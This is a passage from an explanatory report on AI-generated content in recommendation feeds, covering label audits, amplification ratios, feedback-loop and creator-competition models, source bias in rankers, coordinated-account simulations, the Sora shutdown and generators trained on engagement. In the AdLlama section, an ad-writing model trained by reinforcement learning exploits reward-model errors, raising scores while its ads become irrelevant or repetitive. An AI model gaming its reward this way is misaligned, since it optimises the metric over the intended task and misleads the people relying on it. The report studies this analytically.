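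Platform labels are not a reliable measure of how much generated content feeds show. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled only 169 of them. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, an audit with more than 200 items, found similarly patchy results, with LinkedIn and Pinterest doing best. To estimate the total from the number of labels, researchers would need different multipliers for different types of content. Multiplying by three would roughly fit the 516 posts, but only a sixth of the generated misinformation in Europe had a label.

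### Why a high share does not show amplification

Even a perfect count would give only prevalence. Whether ranking favours generated posts also depends on their share of the eligible posts, and the 59% on TikTok is consistent with either answer:

| Generated share of eligible posts | Amplification ratio for a 59% feed share |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9 |
| 40% | 1.5 |
| 59% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.7 |

The same TikTok feed could come from ranking that favors generated posts or ranking that holds them back, depending on how many of the eligible posts are generated. Ranking gives generated posts about one and a half times their share if they make up 40% of eligible posts, but less than their share if they make up 80%. Kapwing acknowledged this problem in its YouTube report, saying that only Google can tell whether the slop reflects the algorithm or the volume of uploads.

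Outsiders can roughly estimate supply. AI services generate up to 9.5 billion videos in 2026, according to the estimate in *Measured from the feed*. Even if people posted all of them on TikTok, generated videos would be less than a tenth of the uploads that Steel and colleagues estimated, and the ratio would be about 6.

Uploads are a poor stand-in for the eligible pool, so this ratio is weaker evidence of amplification than it looks. The estimate covers only services that make video from text, so it leaves out the AI-voiced compilations that Kapwing counted. More importantly, many people post clips for their friends, while nearly everyone who mass-produces videos wants to reach strangers. Suppose that 10 of every 100 uploads are generated, and that all 10 are meant for strangers but only 15 of the 90 human ones are. Generated videos then make up 40% of the posts meant for strangers, and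 the ratio drops from 5.9 to 1.5. Professionally made human videos would also look heavily amplified if they were compared with all uploads.

The supply figures make it unlikely that generated videos fill 59% of a new user's feed simply because they make up 59% of uploads. The ranker may be selecting them because they are AI-generated, or just because it favors videos designed to hold attention.

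### New accounts and missing data

Both Kapwing counts and the AI Forensics searches used new accounts. TikTok says it starts new users with popular content suitable for a broad audience, so a new account shows the platform's default. Like results from new bot accounts in other audits, these are weak evidence of what long-standing users see. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of the advertising that TikTok shows to minors, recommends using older accounts. The direction of the bias is unknown, because someone who has skipped generated videos for a year should see fewer than a new user, and someone who enjoys them should see more.

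To build the eligible pool, researchers would naturally use the interfaces through which platforms give approved academics their data, but these have large gaps. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, recorded every post that TikTok's For You feed and Instagram's Explore feed recommended to two controlled accounts during the 2025 German election and the 2024 US election. Through the official interfaces, they could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram ones.

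On Instagram, a follower threshold explained much of the loss. Meta long gave full data access only for accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49% of the posts in the Instagram feed came from smaller ones. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 100 followers, which would have excluded only 2.5% of the posts. But Science Feedback collected its Instagram posts under the 25,000 limit, with an exception for verified accounts. Its 2.6% figure for generated misinformation on Instagram therefore leaves out nearly all small accounts, including those of mass posters who are just starting out.

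Posts also disappear. By early March 2025, 23% of the TikTok posts that Bekavac and Mayer had collected since January were no longer available, including nearly half of the political ones. Some of the missing posts had more than a million plays. Automated accounts often delete their posts or are shut down, so a pool assembled weeks later probably contains too few generated posts, which would make the amplification ratio too high.

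The interfaces also leave out information that platforms hold. Bekavac and Mayer report that the data Instagram and TikTok send to a user's browser contain fields whose names suggest AI detection, but researchers do not receive these fields through the interfaces. The platforms haven't documented them, so researchers can only guess what they mean.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a study that compares generated posts' share of a ranked feed with their share of a known pool. The study with the closest design is *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. Its AI agents ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024, with 80 for each of 14 personas. Each account had four sessions a day in each of X's two feeds, and together they saw more than 200,000 posts.

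The team measured toxicity, polarisation, political leaning and the size of the author's following, but not whether a post was generated. Adding that label would be a modest change, but the baseline is a bigger obstacle. The chronological feed contains only posts from followed accounts, so, as the researchers point out, their ratio combines the effect of ranking with that of a wider pool. This would inflate the ratio for mass-produced posts from accounts with few followers.

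A better experiment would need five steps:

1. Open several hundred accounts in matched groups and keep them for months. One group watches generated videos to the end, another skips them, and a control group treats every video alike.
2. Save each recommended post immediately, including the video file, because many posts will soon disappear.
3. At the same times, draw a random sample of the posts that the platform could have recommended to each account.
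4. Mix the two sets and have coders classify every item as generated or not, without knowing which set it came from. Include clips of known origin to measure the coders' errors.
5. Calculate the amplification ratio for each account, then average within each group.

The number of accounts matters more than the number of videos when estimating the generated share of a feed. If that share varies between similar accounts with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a figure chosen for illustration, an estimate from one account has a margin of error of about 29 points either way, and an estimate from 100 accounts has a margin of about 3.

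Outsiders can do every step except the third, because only the platform can list the posts it considered for a particular user, and it would have to save each list before the ranker discards it. Researchers could approximate such a list by collecting nearly every post from a given hour, as Steel and colleagues did, but they would have to guess which posts TikTok's filters had already excluded.

Science Feedback's method is an easier first test. Researchers could draw two samples from the same collection of posts, one weighted by views and one unweighted, and classify the posts in both. Dividing the generated share of the weighted sample by that of the unweighted sample would show whether generated posts get more or fewer views than the average post. This comparison would not isolate the effect of ranking, because views also come from followers, searches and shared links.

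Even the full experiment would not show why ranking favours generated posts, if it does. To find out, researchers would have to compare them with human posts of the same length, age and topic from accounts of similar size. If ranking then no longer favoured generated posts, it would be responding to those features rather than to anything specific to AI. On LinkedIn, most of the engagement gap disappeared once Wu and colleagues accounted for length and links.

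## Simulations of ranking and generation feeding each other

Researchers use simulations to study what a feed would look like after a hundred rounds of ranking, viewing and new posts. Counts and audits describe a feed only over days or weeks, and outsiders can't run the longer experiment on a real platform. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) lists 14 studies of feedback involving generative AI, all of them simulations.

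### A toy model of the loop

Suppose generated posts make up a share s of what users see. Their odds are s ÷ (1 − s), so a share of 20% means odds of 0.25. Let r be the engagement a generated post earns per view, divided by what a human post earns. If the platform hands out the next round of exposure in proportion to the engagement from this one, then:

odds(t + 1) = r × odds(t)

Starting from 20%, the generated share develops like this:

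| r | After 10 rounds | After 29 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1.00 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1.01 | 22% | 25% | 40% |
| 1.05 | 29% | 51% | 97% |

With a 5% advantage, generated posts pass half of all exposure in 29 rounds, and with a 1% advantage they do so in 140. Their share stays constant with no advantage (r = 1) and shrinks towards zero when r is below 1. On X, AI-generated misleading posts got slightly more likes and reposts per view than other misleading posts, which would put r slightly above 1, but only for that comparison.

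A round in the toy simulation could be a day or the months it takes producers to change what they make, so 29 rounds doesn't correspond to a specific length of time. The simulation also leaves out at least three things that could change the outcome.

Audiences may tire of generated posts as they see more of them. Suppose r falls as the share s rises, following r = 1.10 − 0.25s. At a 20% share r is 1.05, and at 40% it reaches 1, so the share settles at 40% instead of growing toward 100%.

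Human creators may leave. If 2% of human posts disappear every round and exposure falls with them, generated posts pass a 50% share after 69 rounds, even when r is exactly 1.

Platforms also retrain their rankers on data from feeds that those rankers arranged. If a ranker overrates generated posts, r can exceed 1 even if viewers don't prefer them.

### Human and AI creators in one contest

Researchers can use game theory to work out when creators would leave. A game consists of players, the actions each can take, and each player's pay-off for every combination of actions. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own action, so researchers use it to predict where competition will settle.

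Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, build on the Tullock contest, a standard model in which each player's share of a prize equals their share of the total effort. The players are human creators. Each chooses an amount of content x, which counts both quality and quantity, and all of them together produce s. An AI competes with them and produces αsᵝ, where α measures how efficiently it uses human work as training data and β, between 0 and 1, how fast more data improves it. A creator's pay-off is:

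pay-off = audience × x ÷ (s + αsᵝ) − cost of x

The audience itself grows with s, up to a point, and each extra unit of content costs more than the last.

If 100 creators each make one unit, α is 1 and β is 0.5, the AI produces 10 units. That is ten times what any one person makes, but the AI gets only 9% of the audience (10 ÷ 110). If β is 1, it produces 100 units and gets half of the audience.

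Yao and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium if, as human content increases, the AI improves at least as fast as the audience grows. They also show that, in a large market, the AI changes total human output by at most a constant factor. They call this symbiosis, but the guarantee is weaker than the word suggests. With α = 1 and the study's default values for the other parameters, the upper limit on human output is 2.7 times the lower limit. In the simulations, human output and creators' combined pay-off both fell as the AI became more capable.

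In another version, every creator can give up their own work and use the AI for free. With only one topic, there is an equilibrium in which the creators with the highest costs switch. The share who switch approaches 100% if the number of creators grows much faster than the audience, leaving only the most efficient few making their own work. In simulations with 100 creators, the average pay-off of the remaining humans rose as the AI improved, because their weaker competitors had left. In simulations with several topics and a separate AI competitor, humans moved from popular topics to niche ones once the AI was strong enough.

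With several topics, the competition may never settle. Yao and colleagues construct a case with two creators, A and B. A switches to AI, and B responds to the tougher competition by making less. A's AI then has less human work to learn from, so A goes back to making content by hand. That gives B a reason to switch to AI, and the cycle repeats.

In this model, humans and AI coexist when the audience is large relative to the number of creators, and AI displaces most humans when creators multiply faster than viewers. Automated accounts push a platform towards displacement, since one person can open dozens of them while total viewing time barely changes. The model probably also underestimates displacement, because it makes the AI's output depend on what humans are producing now. If everyone stopped posting, the AI in the model would have nothing to offer, whereas a real generator would keep what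 it has already learned.

### Topics that age and topics that don't

Esmaeili, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?*, let the AI keep what it has learned, but make old material lose value. One human and one AI each offer a post per round, and a user picks one of them. The AI's posts on a topic get closer to human quality as its stock of human posts on that topic grows. Each past post counts for less every round, by a factor d. If the human posts on the topic every round, the stock approaches:

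d + d² + d³ + … = d ÷ (1 − d)

For news, where d might be 0.5, the stock never exceeds 1 post. At d = 0.9, the limit is 9 posts. For historical facts, d is 1 and the stock grows without limit.

On topics where content doesn't go out of date, the AI's posts eventually become nearly as good as the human creator's, and users choose the human about half the time. A creator whose costs exceed half the value of a user then loses money on every post. Esmaeili and colleagues conclude that humans will at some point stop posting on such topics, and give an efficient method for creators to earn as much as possible before then.

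Esmaeili and colleagues prove that, on topics where content goes out of date, a human who never pauses posting can end up with a tiny fraction of the best possible payoff. Pausing lets the AI's material go stale, so their recommended strategy alternates bursts of posting with silence, which guarantees roughly half of the best possible payoff. The strategy works only if all humans act as one team, which is how they interpret the single human player in their model. A news creator who paused alone would mostly lose the audience to rivals who kept posting, and the AI would learn from those rivals instead.

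A platform that owns a generator could also pay creators for their material. In *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025), the platform returns a fraction of its AI revenue to creators who let its generator learn from their work. A creator gains from sharing only if that fraction exceeds their own share of all the content on the platform, including the AI's. With 100 equal creators and nobody sharing yet, the fraction must exceed 1%. A creator who makes 40% of the content would need more than 40%, because their work would strengthen a competitor that takes their audience. Once one small creator shares, the AI's output grows and everyone else's share of the content falls, which lowers the fraction they need. Others may then share too, even if they would all have been better off holding out.

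### Quality and clickbait rise together

These models include rewards for good content but leave out the tricks that raise engagement without pleasing anyone. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) includes both in one game. Each creator chooses how much quality and how many "gaming tricks", such as sensational wording, to put into a post. The platform then shows the user the most engaging post among those worth the user's time. A creator earns 1 if the post is shown, minus the cost of making it, which applies whether or not it is shown.

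In one simple case, with numbers chosen for illustration:

- cost = quality + 0.1 × tricks
- engagement = quality + tricks
- value to the viewer = 1 + quality − tricks

Two creators with the same budget could make these posts:

| | Quality | Tricks | Cost | Engagement | Value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain post | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.65 |
| Post with tricks | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.65 | 2.00 | 0 |

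Engagement ranking selects the post with tricks, even though it leaves the viewer no better off than closing the app. Viewers won't accept a post that leaves them worse off than closing the app, so a creator who adds more tricks must add quality to compensate. Among posts aimed at similar viewers, those with the most tricks therefore have the most quality.

Immorlica and colleagues tested this prediction on survey data that Milli's team had collected from 1,730 Twitter users. They used readers' ratings of the author's anger to measure tricks and the number of likes to measure quality. They found a weak positive correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feeds and 0.09 in the chronological ones, but none for non-political tweets in the chronological feeds. Likes are a poor measure of quality here because anger may simply attract likes, which would produce the same correlation even if no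 creator had put any effort into quality.

The game's best-known result is that engagement ranking leaves viewers worse off than random recommendations would, if all viewers are alike and a post made without effort has some value to them. Random recommendations give creators no reason to put in effort, so viewers get plain posts, worth 1 in the example. Under engagement ranking, creators compete by adding tricks until most of that value is gone.

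Generative AI makes tricks cheaper. In the version with identical viewers, this raises the average quality of what people consume, because creators spend less of their budget on tricks and more on quality. Viewers don't benefit, since creators still use more tricks than before, which cancels out the extra quality. Generative AI also cuts the cost of quality, which this comparison doesn't cover.

Some of these results reverse when viewers differ in how much clickbait they tolerate. Each creator then targets one group and invests less, because one group is a smaller audience. When there are N sufficiently different groups and clickbait takes creators no effort to add, Immorlica and colleagues construct cases in which average quality is at most 1/N, compared with 2/3 when the platform ranks by quality alone. Engagement ranking can then produce less engagement than quality ranking, which cannot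 happen when viewers are alike. In their examples with two groups, engagement ranking gives higher welfare than random recommendations in some cases and lower welfare in others, so the claim that it is worse than chance holds only under particular assumptions about the audience.

### Rankers that favour generated text

Ranking software can favour generated posts even if neither creators nor viewers do. Source bias is the tendency of some retrieval and ranking models to score generated text above human text with the same meaning. Researchers usually measure it by having a language model rewrite human passages, then checking which version a search model ranks higher.

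The bias would change r in the toy model. If viewers engage 3% less with generated posts, but the ranker gives those posts 5% more exposure than their engagement justifies, then r is 0.97 × 1.05, or about 1.02. Generated posts then pass half of all exposure after 76 rounds, even though viewers engage with them less.

Zhou, Dai and colleagues studied this loop in recommender systems in *Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias* (2024). The version first released as *Source Echo Chamber* (2024) describes how generated items enter the candidate pool, then users' histories, and finally the data that trains the next recommender. The team simulated three phases, in which human content dominates, the two kinds coexist, and generated content dominates. The bias toward generated items grew across these phases, and the recommender showed them disproportionately often. The team also reports a correction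 that interrupts the loop while treating the recommender as a black box.

The loop starts only if the ranker favours generated text, and recent work suggests that this depends on its training data. Earlier researchers had attributed the bias to the similar architecture of search models and language models, or to a preference for text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) tested models at different stages of training. Training on generated text or on MS MARCO, a widely used set of search queries and passages, consistently pushed models towards generated text. Training on another human-written collection, NQ320K, pushed them towards human text, and training on a third, SciFact, had no consistent effect. Perplexity did not predict which passages the models preferred.

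*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) offers an explanation that fits this pattern. Search models learn from examples of relevant and irrelevant passages. If the relevant ones also differ in surface style, a model can learn to treat that style as a sign of relevance, and the style is more common in generated text. If this is right, source bias comes from the training data, so a company could measure it and train it away.

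These 2026 studies tested the bias in search but did not repeat the loop that Zhou and colleagues simulated. They also tested models trained on relevance, while social platforms train their rankers on user behavior. X's Phoenix component retrieves posts by matching learned representations, much as these search models do, so it could develop a bias of this kind. The direction of that bias would depend on the engagement data, which nobody outside X can inspect.

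### Coordinated accounts inside a simulated feed

Other simulations start with accounts that try to exploit the ranking. *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (2024) simulates AI accounts competing with people for views. The researchers gave the AI accounts different advantages, such as posting more often, changing their content faster or having more influence on the recommendation algorithm. More influence and more frequent posting raised the AI accounts' share of views the most. The finding on frequency fits the calculations on mass posting. But the researchers built the recommendation advantage into the simulation, so it can't show that real platforms give AI accounts one.

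*CHASE* (2026) used language models to rewrite documents over 20 rounds, in six recommendation and question-answering domains, to match the features of documents that ranked well. Different families of models did the ranking, the rewriting and the judging of quality, so that no model rated its own work. Control runs with no rewriting, or with rewriting towards random targets, indicate that rewriting alone doesn't explain how the documents changed. The setting is closer to websites competing for a mention in a chatbot's answer than to a social feed, but producers who copy formats that did well on TikTok follow the same procedure.

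Li, Shao and Lyu (2026), in *CoSimRec*, provide the most detailed numbers. They simulated 200 users and 1,000 items, 40 of which were targets that a group of coordinated accounts wanted to promote. Public data on news reading (MIND), film ratings (MovieLens) and music listening (LastFM) supplied the users' histories. Each of the 30 steps ran as follows:

1. The coordinated accounts interact with the target items.
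2. The simulator updates each item's popularity and the other signals that the ranker uses.
3. The ranker gives every ordinary user a list of ten items.
4. Ordinary users click, like, comment or share, with probabilities that depend on their interests and on the item's popularity, quality, freshness and emotional intensity.
5. The simulator adds these responses to the signals for the next step.

Li and colleagues compared three rankers. One picks at random, one ranks by popularity, and the "feedback" ranker uses a weighted sum much like X's, though over different ingredients:

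score = match with the user + popularity + freshness + behaviour of similar users + quality

The main metric, exposure lift, is the targets' share of ordinary users' slots minus their share in an identical run without coordination. It resembles the amplification ratio but subtracts the baseline instead of dividing by it. The table gives the average lift over ten runs, in percentage points, when the coordinated accounts concentrated on the same targets in short periods.

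| Data | Random ranking | Popularity ranking | Feedback ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.0 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Films | 0.0 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Music | 0.0 | 47.0 | 39.4 |

Coordination had no effect under random ranking, so ranking must have caused the targets to be shown to ordinary users. On the music data, 1,120 coordinated interactions produced up to 28,000 extra appearances in ordinary users' lists, or up to about 25 per interaction. People tend to replay the same artists, which may let popularity build up, but Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

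The 47-point lift is close to a worst case. When Li and colleagues increased the number of users and left the coordinated activity unchanged, the lift on the music data fell. Trained recommenders were also harder to manipulate than popularity rankings. With LightGCN, which learns from the network of interactions between users and items, fake profiles had practically no effect on film recommendations until they reached an injection rate of 20%. At 25% the lift was about 3.5 points, and it appeared only if the fake profiles had also interacted with popular films, which connected them to real users.

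CoSimRec does not mark items as human-made or generated. Its coordinated accounts supply fake engagement, whereas the mass posters on TikTok mainly supply posts and wait for real viewers. The simulation would apply more directly to an operator with generative tools, who could do both. It also suggests that knowing which items are suspect helps a platform less than one might expect. Giving the feedback ranker each item's risk level cut the lift from 8.4 to 3.9 points for news, but only from 39.4 to about 33 for music.

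### Conventional and generative recommenders

In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined whether generative recommenders, a newer type, narrow what people see. A conventional recommender scores each item in a catalogue, while a generative one represents each item as a short sequence of codes and predicts those codes one at a time, as a chatbot predicts words. It does not create or change the content it recommends, so the study tests only the ranking side of the loop between ranking and generation.

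Yang and colleagues used Amazon purchase histories for 4,905 buyers of office products and 19,412 buyers of toys and games. For each buyer, a language model (Qwen3-8B) wrote a profile from the real history and then simulated that buyer. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender offered five products, the simulated buyer chose exactly one, and the researchers retrained the recommender on all the choices.

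They measured how similar different users' lists became by dividing the number of products two lists share by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five with one product in common score 1 ÷ 9, or 0.11. They also used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products get equal exposure and approaches 1 when a few get nearly all of it.

| Recommender | Type | List similarity at the end, office | List similarity at the end, toys | Gini coefficient, toys (start → end) |
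|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Conventional | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 → 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | Conventional | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 → 0.760 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 → 0.970 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 → 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing than conventional ones, and the office data support this. On the toys data, OneRec's users ended up with more similar lists than users of either conventional system. Both generative systems also concentrated exposure on fewer products than the conventional ones, at the start and at the end, but they showed a wider range of product categories, so the conclusion depends on whether one counts products or categories.

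The generative systems also drew their recommendations from fewer and fewer regions of the catalogue, even though users were seeing different products. The first code selects a broad region, and TIGER's ten most common first codes covered 27% of its recommendations at the start of the office simulation and 87% by the end. Larger models narrowed less. On the toys data, the 3-billion-parameter version of OneRec was still using 129 first codes at the end, against 63 for the 0.5-billion version.

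### How far simulated users resemble people

Both 2026 simulations start from real histories, but the responses that drive the loop are mostly invented. Li and colleagues fitted a click model to real data only for news. It predicted clicks only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using it in the simulation raised the lift from 8.5 to 10.2 points. That makes the direction of the news result more credible, but the film and music results, which have the largest lifts, were not checked this way.

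Yang and colleagues did not compare their simulated buyers with real ones. A simulated buyer must choose one product in every cycle, so it can't get bored, ignore the list or leave. In a feed, those responses would push r below 1. The language model always gave its most likely answer, and each configuration ran once, so the study can't measure how much the results vary by chance. Small gaps in the table, such as 0.057 against 0.050, may be due to chance.

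The choice of simulated user can also change who clicks on what. When Li and colleagues replaced their scoring formula with a language model, the two rankings of the items were only moderately similar. Lift was near zero in that short test, so it doesn't show whether their main result would hold with language-model users.

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, tied their simulation more closely to evidence. They asked whether chatbots would drift apart politically if Democrats and Republicans chose different ones and each company trained its chatbot on its own users' feedback. They based users' choices on an experiment with 1,884 Americans, and the chatbots' response to feedback on real language models trained on simulated partisan ratings. They then simulated 5,000 users and four chatbots.

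This evidence was not enough to determine whether the loop would amplify initial differences. In the experiment, Democrats' and Republicans' choices differed by 10.3 percentage points at first and by 19.9 in a later task where participants were paid for accuracy. Either gap could mean that people react strongly to small political differences between chatbots or weakly to large ones. Depending on how large those differences are assumed to be, the first gap implies a sensitivity of 1.03 or 2.07, and the second 2.02 or 4.03. Across this range, some simulations amplified the initial differences and others didn't, so the data were not enough to determine whether r in the toy model was above or below 1.

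Their control runs were more decisive. The drift largely disappeared when they randomly reassigned feedback among the chatbots, so that each learned from all the chatbots' users. In a separate training experiment, two copies of a model trained on feedback from opposite partisan audiences gave different answers to 31.9% of unseen questions. When both copies learned from the same pooled feedback, they differed on 3.8%.

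Comparisons of this kind hold up best when the assumptions change. In CoSimRec, coordination increased exposure under popularity and feedback ranking on all three datasets, but never under random ranking. In the simulation by Yang and colleagues, exposure became more concentrated with all four recommenders on both datasets. The sizes and speeds of effects are far less stable, with sizes ranging from 2.6 to 47 points under the same popularity ranking. Predictions about human creators depend on how fast their number grows relative to the audience, and predictions about source bias depend on the training data.

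Platforms can test such models on real users. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) models how a recommender reinforces users' preferences and tests a remedy on a large video platform. Reducing exposure to potentially objectionable videos raised engagement by up to 2%. The platform could therefore use the remedy without losing engagement, but the test did not measure the feedback loop itself.

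To measure the loop, a platform could train one ranker on data from the feeds it arranged and a second on data from a small, randomly ordered feed. After every retraining, it would compare the share of generated posts in each ranker's selections. If the share rises only with the first ranker, the loop is causing the growth. If it rises equally with both, the cause is more likely to be viewers' tastes or the supply of posts.

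## Companies that both generate content and rank it

Several companies that could test the loop on real users now own both feeds and generators. ByteDance has TikTok and the video model Seedance, Google has YouTube and Veo, and Kuaishou has its short-video apps and Kling, as the research firm Sacra notes in *Why Sora failed* (2026). Meta also has both, and X has Grok. Some of these companies have trained generators on engagement data, mostly to make advertisements. Meta and OpenAI also built feeds that contained only generated video.

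### Sora and Vibes

Meta launched Vibes, a scrolling feed of short generated videos, in its Meta AI app in September 2025. OpenAI followed with the Sora app on 30 September. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wanted some of the attention people were giving to TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Sora users could generate a short clip from a typed description, put themselves in it, and scroll through clips other people had made the same way.

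In his launch post for Sora, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that it was easy to imagine everyone "being sucked into an RL-optimized slop feed", according to Messina on the website Product Hunt. RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to raise a score. Altman said OpenAI would instead optimise for long-term satisfaction, judged by whether most users, looking back over six months, would feel that Sora had made their lives better.

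In *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026), OpenAI said its ranking favoured creativity and participation over passive scrolling. Users could tell the algorithm what they were in the mood for, and parents could switch off personalisation for their teenagers. The team told Sequoia Capital, an investor in OpenAI, that nearly everyone made a video on their first day and that 70% made one when they came back, but nobody outside the company has checked those figures.

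Early interest in Sora faded quickly. The best usage figures come from a Wall Street Journal report, which The Decoder summarises in *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. Sora grew to about a million users, fell to around 500,000 and never recovered. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* specifies that these were daily users. Monthly downloads fell from more than three million in November 2025 to about 1.1 million in February 2026, according to Appfigures data in IBTimes UK.

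Sora still had 4.7 million monthly users in March 2026, according to a Sensor Tower estimate reported in Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026). If about 500,000 of them opened it on a given day, the average monthly user opened it about three days a month. The three-day figure is rough because the two user counts come from different sources.

At a million dollars a day, Sora cost OpenAI about $2 per daily user, roughly the price of one video at the commercial rates that AI Forensics used. According to ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success*, Sora's monthly in-app purchases peaked at $540,000 in December 2025. That would cover about half a day's costs, but it excludes ChatGPT subscriptions, which brought in most of Sora's income.

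OpenAI tried to avoid a slop feed by steering users towards making videos, which probably raised its costs. A platform can generate one video and show it to a million people who only scroll, but it has to generate a new video for each person who makes one.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, AP reported. It shut the app and website on 26 April and set 24 September as the end date for the API, which lets other software use the model, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Sora was using a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it, Axios reported, and its research team moved to simulating the physical world for robotics. The Journal also described copyright problems and a worry inside OpenAI that low-quality videos made for engagement would damage its brand.

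### What Sora's decline says about demand

Sora's numbers are good evidence that few people wanted to keep visiting a separate app for generated video, but much weaker evidence that people don't want to watch it. Sacra argues that people watched AI videos, and made them go viral, on Instagram and TikTok, which they already used. People can see generated video in a mixed feed without deciding to.

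The Sora app also had disadvantages unrelated to how its videos were made. It was new and had to compete with apps where people already followed their friends and favourite creators. Free users could make only about five ten-second videos a day, and at first needed an invitation. After complaints from families and an actors' union, OpenAI restricted videos of public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr., which had been among the app's best-known clips. Isolating the effect of generated content would require comparing Sora with a similar new app filled with human-made video.

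OpenAI did not set out to maximise viewing time, so Sora's decline also can't show how long people would keep watching an all-generated feed ranked purely for engagement. There was clearly some demand for making videos, since Kling, a video generator rather than a social feed, averaged 7.8 million monthly users in March, well ahead of Sora.

Meta can show generated videos to people who already use its apps. In early 2026 it was testing a separate app for Vibes, but its larger plan does not depend on anyone choosing such an app. On an earnings call in January 2026, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that people would soon open Meta's apps and find an AI that understands them and shows them content or generates it for them personally. To do that, Meta would need a generator that learns what makes people respond, and it had already built one for advertisements.

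### AdLlama: training a generator on clicks

Since November 2023, Meta has offered advertisers a tool that uses a language model to suggest variations of their ad text. Advertisers can pick up to five versions to run, edit them or ignore the suggestions. Meta's delivery system then shows the versions that perform best. Meta trained the first model to imitate example ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a successor, AdLlama, to write text that people click on.

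Jiang and colleagues started with ads that people had written. Many advertisers had already tested several texts for the same ad, with the same image, title and target audience. If one version had a higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views), the text was the likely reason. The researchers kept English texts with at least 2,000 views each and built about 7 million pairs, marking the version with the higher rate as the winner.

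They then trained a reward model, which gives each text a score r. The scores predict which of two texts will win:

chance that text 1 beats text 2 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 0.3 gives about 57%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded winners as well as possible. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to predict each text's click-through rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

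Finally, they used reinforcement learning to make the language model write texts that the reward model scores highly. The full objective has two penalties:

objective = reward − β × divergence − α × length

Without the length penalty, the model wrote longer and longer ads. Divergence measures how far the model's word choices have moved from those of the imitation-trained model it started from, and penalizing it stops the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. The constants β and α set the strength of the penalties.

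The penalties alone weren't enough. The reward model picked the winner in only about 57% of pairs it had not seen, which left the ad-generating model plenty of errors to exploit. During training, the scores kept rising while the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose which version of the ad-generating model to keep using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human ratings.

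### What the Facebook trial measured

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either AdLlama or the imitation-trained model. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% versus 3.1% (p = 0.03). Based on the standard error, the 95% range is roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 6.7%. Comparing total clicks and total views without adjusting for differences between advertisers gives a 13% gain.

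Advertisers with AdLlama also ran more versions of their ads, 19.9 on average against 16.8, although they created about the same number of ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But Meta's delivery system favours the versions that do best, and more versions give it more to choose from. Part of the 6.7% in the main result may come from this extra choice rather than from better writing, and the trial can't separate the two.

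AdLlama only partly closed the loop between generating ads and learning from their results. Jiang and colleagues trained it once, on the past performance of human-written ads, and an advertiser had to approve every text before it ran. They suggest training each new version on the results of ads generated by the previous one, which they expect would help the model adapt to new trends and perhaps discover some itself.

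The objective does not reward accuracy. The divergence penalty might preserve some of the starting model's truthfulness, and advertisers have reason to reject false claims about their own products. But Jiang and colleagues measured clicks, views and the number of ads, and did not report whether the ads became more or less truthful.

### Kuaishou's videos for predicted tastes

Kuaishou has connected a video generator to its recommender much more tightly. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation as Generation*, describe a system that makes ads for the tastes the recommender predicts. It runs in the advertising system of a platform with more than 400 million daily users, and works in four steps:

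1. An encoder turns each existing video into two sets of codes. One set describes the content, such as its products and topics, and the other describes the style, such as its pace and mood.
2. A recommender reads a user's profile and history and predicts the codes of a video that would interest them. An ordinary generative recommender would stop here and look up the closest existing video.
3. A language model turns the predicted codes into a shot-by-shot script, along with information about the product being advertised.
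4. Three AI agents plan the pictures, sound and effects, call on video generators, and revise the result up to twice.

Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who is a woman aged 25 to 34 and likes videos about baby care, household basics and bargains. The system turns those interests into a script and then an ad.

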